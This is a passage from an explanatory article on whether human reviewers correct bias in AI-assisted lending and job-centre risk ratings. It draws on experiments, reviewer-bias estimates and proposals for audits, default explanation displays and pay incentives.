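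The fair model was also only fair in a limited sense. Its makers first tried a toolkit that reduces bias, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality together, so they left both out. The model still used income and education, which could act as proxies for them. It also preferred applicants under 35, although age is a protected characteristic.

The experiment differs from most credit decisions because participants had to reject one applicant in each pair, and because returning points in a game is different from repaying a loan over four years. But the participants were professionals who had a warning and could see the grade for gender. Reviewers with an ordinary contribution chart would usually have less help recognising discrimination.

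### The company's interests

Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the participants afterwards. Most did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination, particularly by AI. They generally thought their job was to represent their employer, and some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it was part of the company's strategy. One interviewee who worked in finance said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people."

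Thirteen volunteers cannot show how common this view is, but it fits Chan's finding that people avoided uncomfortable explanations more often when they shared the lender's interest in repayment. An employee may recognise that a recommendation is unfair and still think correcting it is somebody else's job. The interviewees also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a model, which suggests some would have used that guidance.

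### Charts that confirm what people believe

An explanation can also make reviewers more confident in beliefs they already hold. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović studied this in a field experiment at a public employment agency in the European Union, where counsellors assess each newly unemployed person's risk of staying out of work for a year or more. From October 2019 to June 2020, a model rated each person's risk as low, medium or high. Counsellors could keep or change the rating, and then stated their confidence from 1 to 5. At three of the six job centres in the experiment, counsellors also saw the six facts with the largest Shapley values.

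The researchers inferred what counsellors believed from the facts that best predicted their final ratings. Counsellors became more confident when the chart included at least four of these facts. The chart raised confidence by 0.28 points more in these cases than in cases where none matched, but by only 0.03 points more than in cases where up to two matched, so the effect depends heavily on which cases are compared.

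The facts that led counsellors to raise a person's risk above the model's rating included a non-EU nationality and limited schooling. The chart raised counsellors' confidence in their upward changes by 0.27 points more when it showed at least two such facts than when it showed none. The chart explained the model's rating, but counsellors could take it as support for departing from that rating.

A chart that contradicts people's beliefs can also make their ratings less accurate. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 5,728 people from the same experiment whom the model had rated as high risk. The model associated a university degree with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, while counsellors thought a degree lowered it. Showing the chart reduced the accuracy of the final ratings by about ten percentage points more when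 it included the degree than when it did not. Most of the loss came from cases where counsellors changed the model's rating.

These results come from only six job centres, and the researchers randomised whole centres, so local differences could explain some of the results. The outcome period also overlapped with the pandemic, when ordinary ideas about who would find work may have been less reliable than usual. Wan and colleagues accept that counsellors' beliefs could have improved decisions under other circumstances.

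A credit reviewer who rejects a bar on Ms Brandt's chart may likewise be correcting an unfair pattern in the model or imposing a mistaken belief of their own. A log that records only the override doesn't show which of the two happened.

### Reviewers' own preferences

Human reviewers can discriminate even when no model is involved. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) studied 311,200 applications to an Asian microlender between January 2015 and September 2017. Staff decided the applications without AI, and the company randomly assigned each new application to a reviewer.

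Hu and colleagues separated two kinds of bias. A reviewer with a belief-based bias thinks that one group is less likely to repay than its other recorded facts suggest. A reviewer with a preference-based bias favours a group even when the expected profit is the same. In simplified form, their model of a reviewer is

value of approving = z × [p × profit − (1 − p) × loss] − c

Here p is the chance of repayment. It is calculated from Q, the reviewer's view of the applicant's credit quality, using the same conversion from log-odds as Ms Brandt's model. The factor z sets the weight of money in the decision. Belief-based bias changes Q, while c measures preference-based bias.

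Both biases favoured women. Being a man lowered Q by 0.10, so reviewers acted as if a man's odds of repaying were about 10% lower than those of a woman with the same recorded facts. This belief-based bias faded as reviewers saw how individual borrowers repaid, but a separate preference against men remained.

The company had approved every applicant during a one-month experiment, so Hu and colleagues could simulate fairer decisions using outcomes for all applicants. Among people who would repay, the approval rate was 9.7 percentage points higher for women than for men. Removing the preference-based bias narrowed the gap to 6.9 points.

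*Human-Algorithmic Bias*, the later version by Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), reports that removing either bias also raised the company's profits, mainly by approving more men who would repay. Women on the platform did repay more reliably on average, but reviewers gave that difference too much weight. Machine-learning models trained on the company's data were less biased than its reviewers, even without any fairness constraint.

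The estimates hold only if the equations describe reviewers' thinking reasonably well. They still cast doubt on reviewers as a safeguard, because a person at this lender who overrode the model might have reintroduced a bias that the model had reduced. The direction of the bias is also hard to guess. A programme that trained reviewers to watch only for unfairness to women would have missed the main problem here.

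### Default displays, pay and audits

Still, reviewers sometimes help. The gender gap narrowed in Lu and Zhang's microlending experiment, for instance. Lenders need to know what they can change to make that more likely.

Showing explanations by default would prevent reviewers from avoiding them, at least if they read the screen, but it would not by itself solve the problem of reviewers failing to correct the model. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw the grades automatically, as did the counsellors who received charts, and neither group reliably corrected the model.

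A screen could also explain whether a recommendation meets a chosen standard of fairness. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested this with parole decisions. The explanations slightly improved decision-making but did not significantly reduce people's tendency to defer to the model. They may also move reviewers towards the standard the designers chose, so the lender has to be able to defend it.

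Tying pay to loan performance has mixed effects. Chan's participants avoided explanations more often when repayment determined their bonus. At the Chinese small-business lender, favouritism towards borrowers from an officer's own province became less costly after the company began to reward loan quality. These findings are compatible because rewarding repayment discourages favouritism that loses money but gives reviewers a reason to overlook discrimination that appears profitable.

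A lender could evaluate reviewers on how they handle a case as well as on repayment. In Chan's study, participants could reduce the earnings of others who had followed a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender mattered. If the override log shows who never opens the explanations, a supervisor can ask why. Some reviewers would open them just to have it logged, but they could no longer say they didn't have the information.

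Audits across many cases are the strongest reply, because they can reveal patterns that no reviewer can see in one application. Suppose reviewers consider 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar estimated risks, and approve 45% of the men and 39% of the women. The 95% interval for the difference is about 2 to 10 percentage points. If a single reviewer handled 50 of each and approved them at about the same rates, the interval would run from 13 points in women's favour to 25 in men's. Neither that reviewer nor a supervisor could tell from those cases whether there was a problem.

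The lender should audit the model separately by comparing predicted and actual default rates for men and women. This can reveal a proxy that overstates one group's risk, even if every chart is accurate. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) likewise recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

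Audits can also miss discrimination. A lender that doesn't record ethnicity cannot compare approval rates by ethnicity. Selective labels also distort comparisons of default rates, because the lender sees repayment only for applicants it approved, and reviewers may have demanded stronger evidence from one group. Approving every applicant for a period would remove this distortion, as it did for Hu and colleagues, but it would be expensive for larger loans.

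An audit also cannot decide an individual case, but it can change what reviewers see in later ones. Suppose an audit finds that time in the current job overstates the risk of women returning from parental leave, because some employers give them a new contract and restart the count. If Ms Brandt is one of these women and has worked for the same employer for 45 months, correcting the count lowers its contribution from +0.45 to +0.05 and her estimated risk from 18.2% to 13.0%. Her reviewer could make this correction if she mentioned the new contract, but if the lender changed the definition of the field, the correction would also apply to applicants who didn't think to mention theirs.
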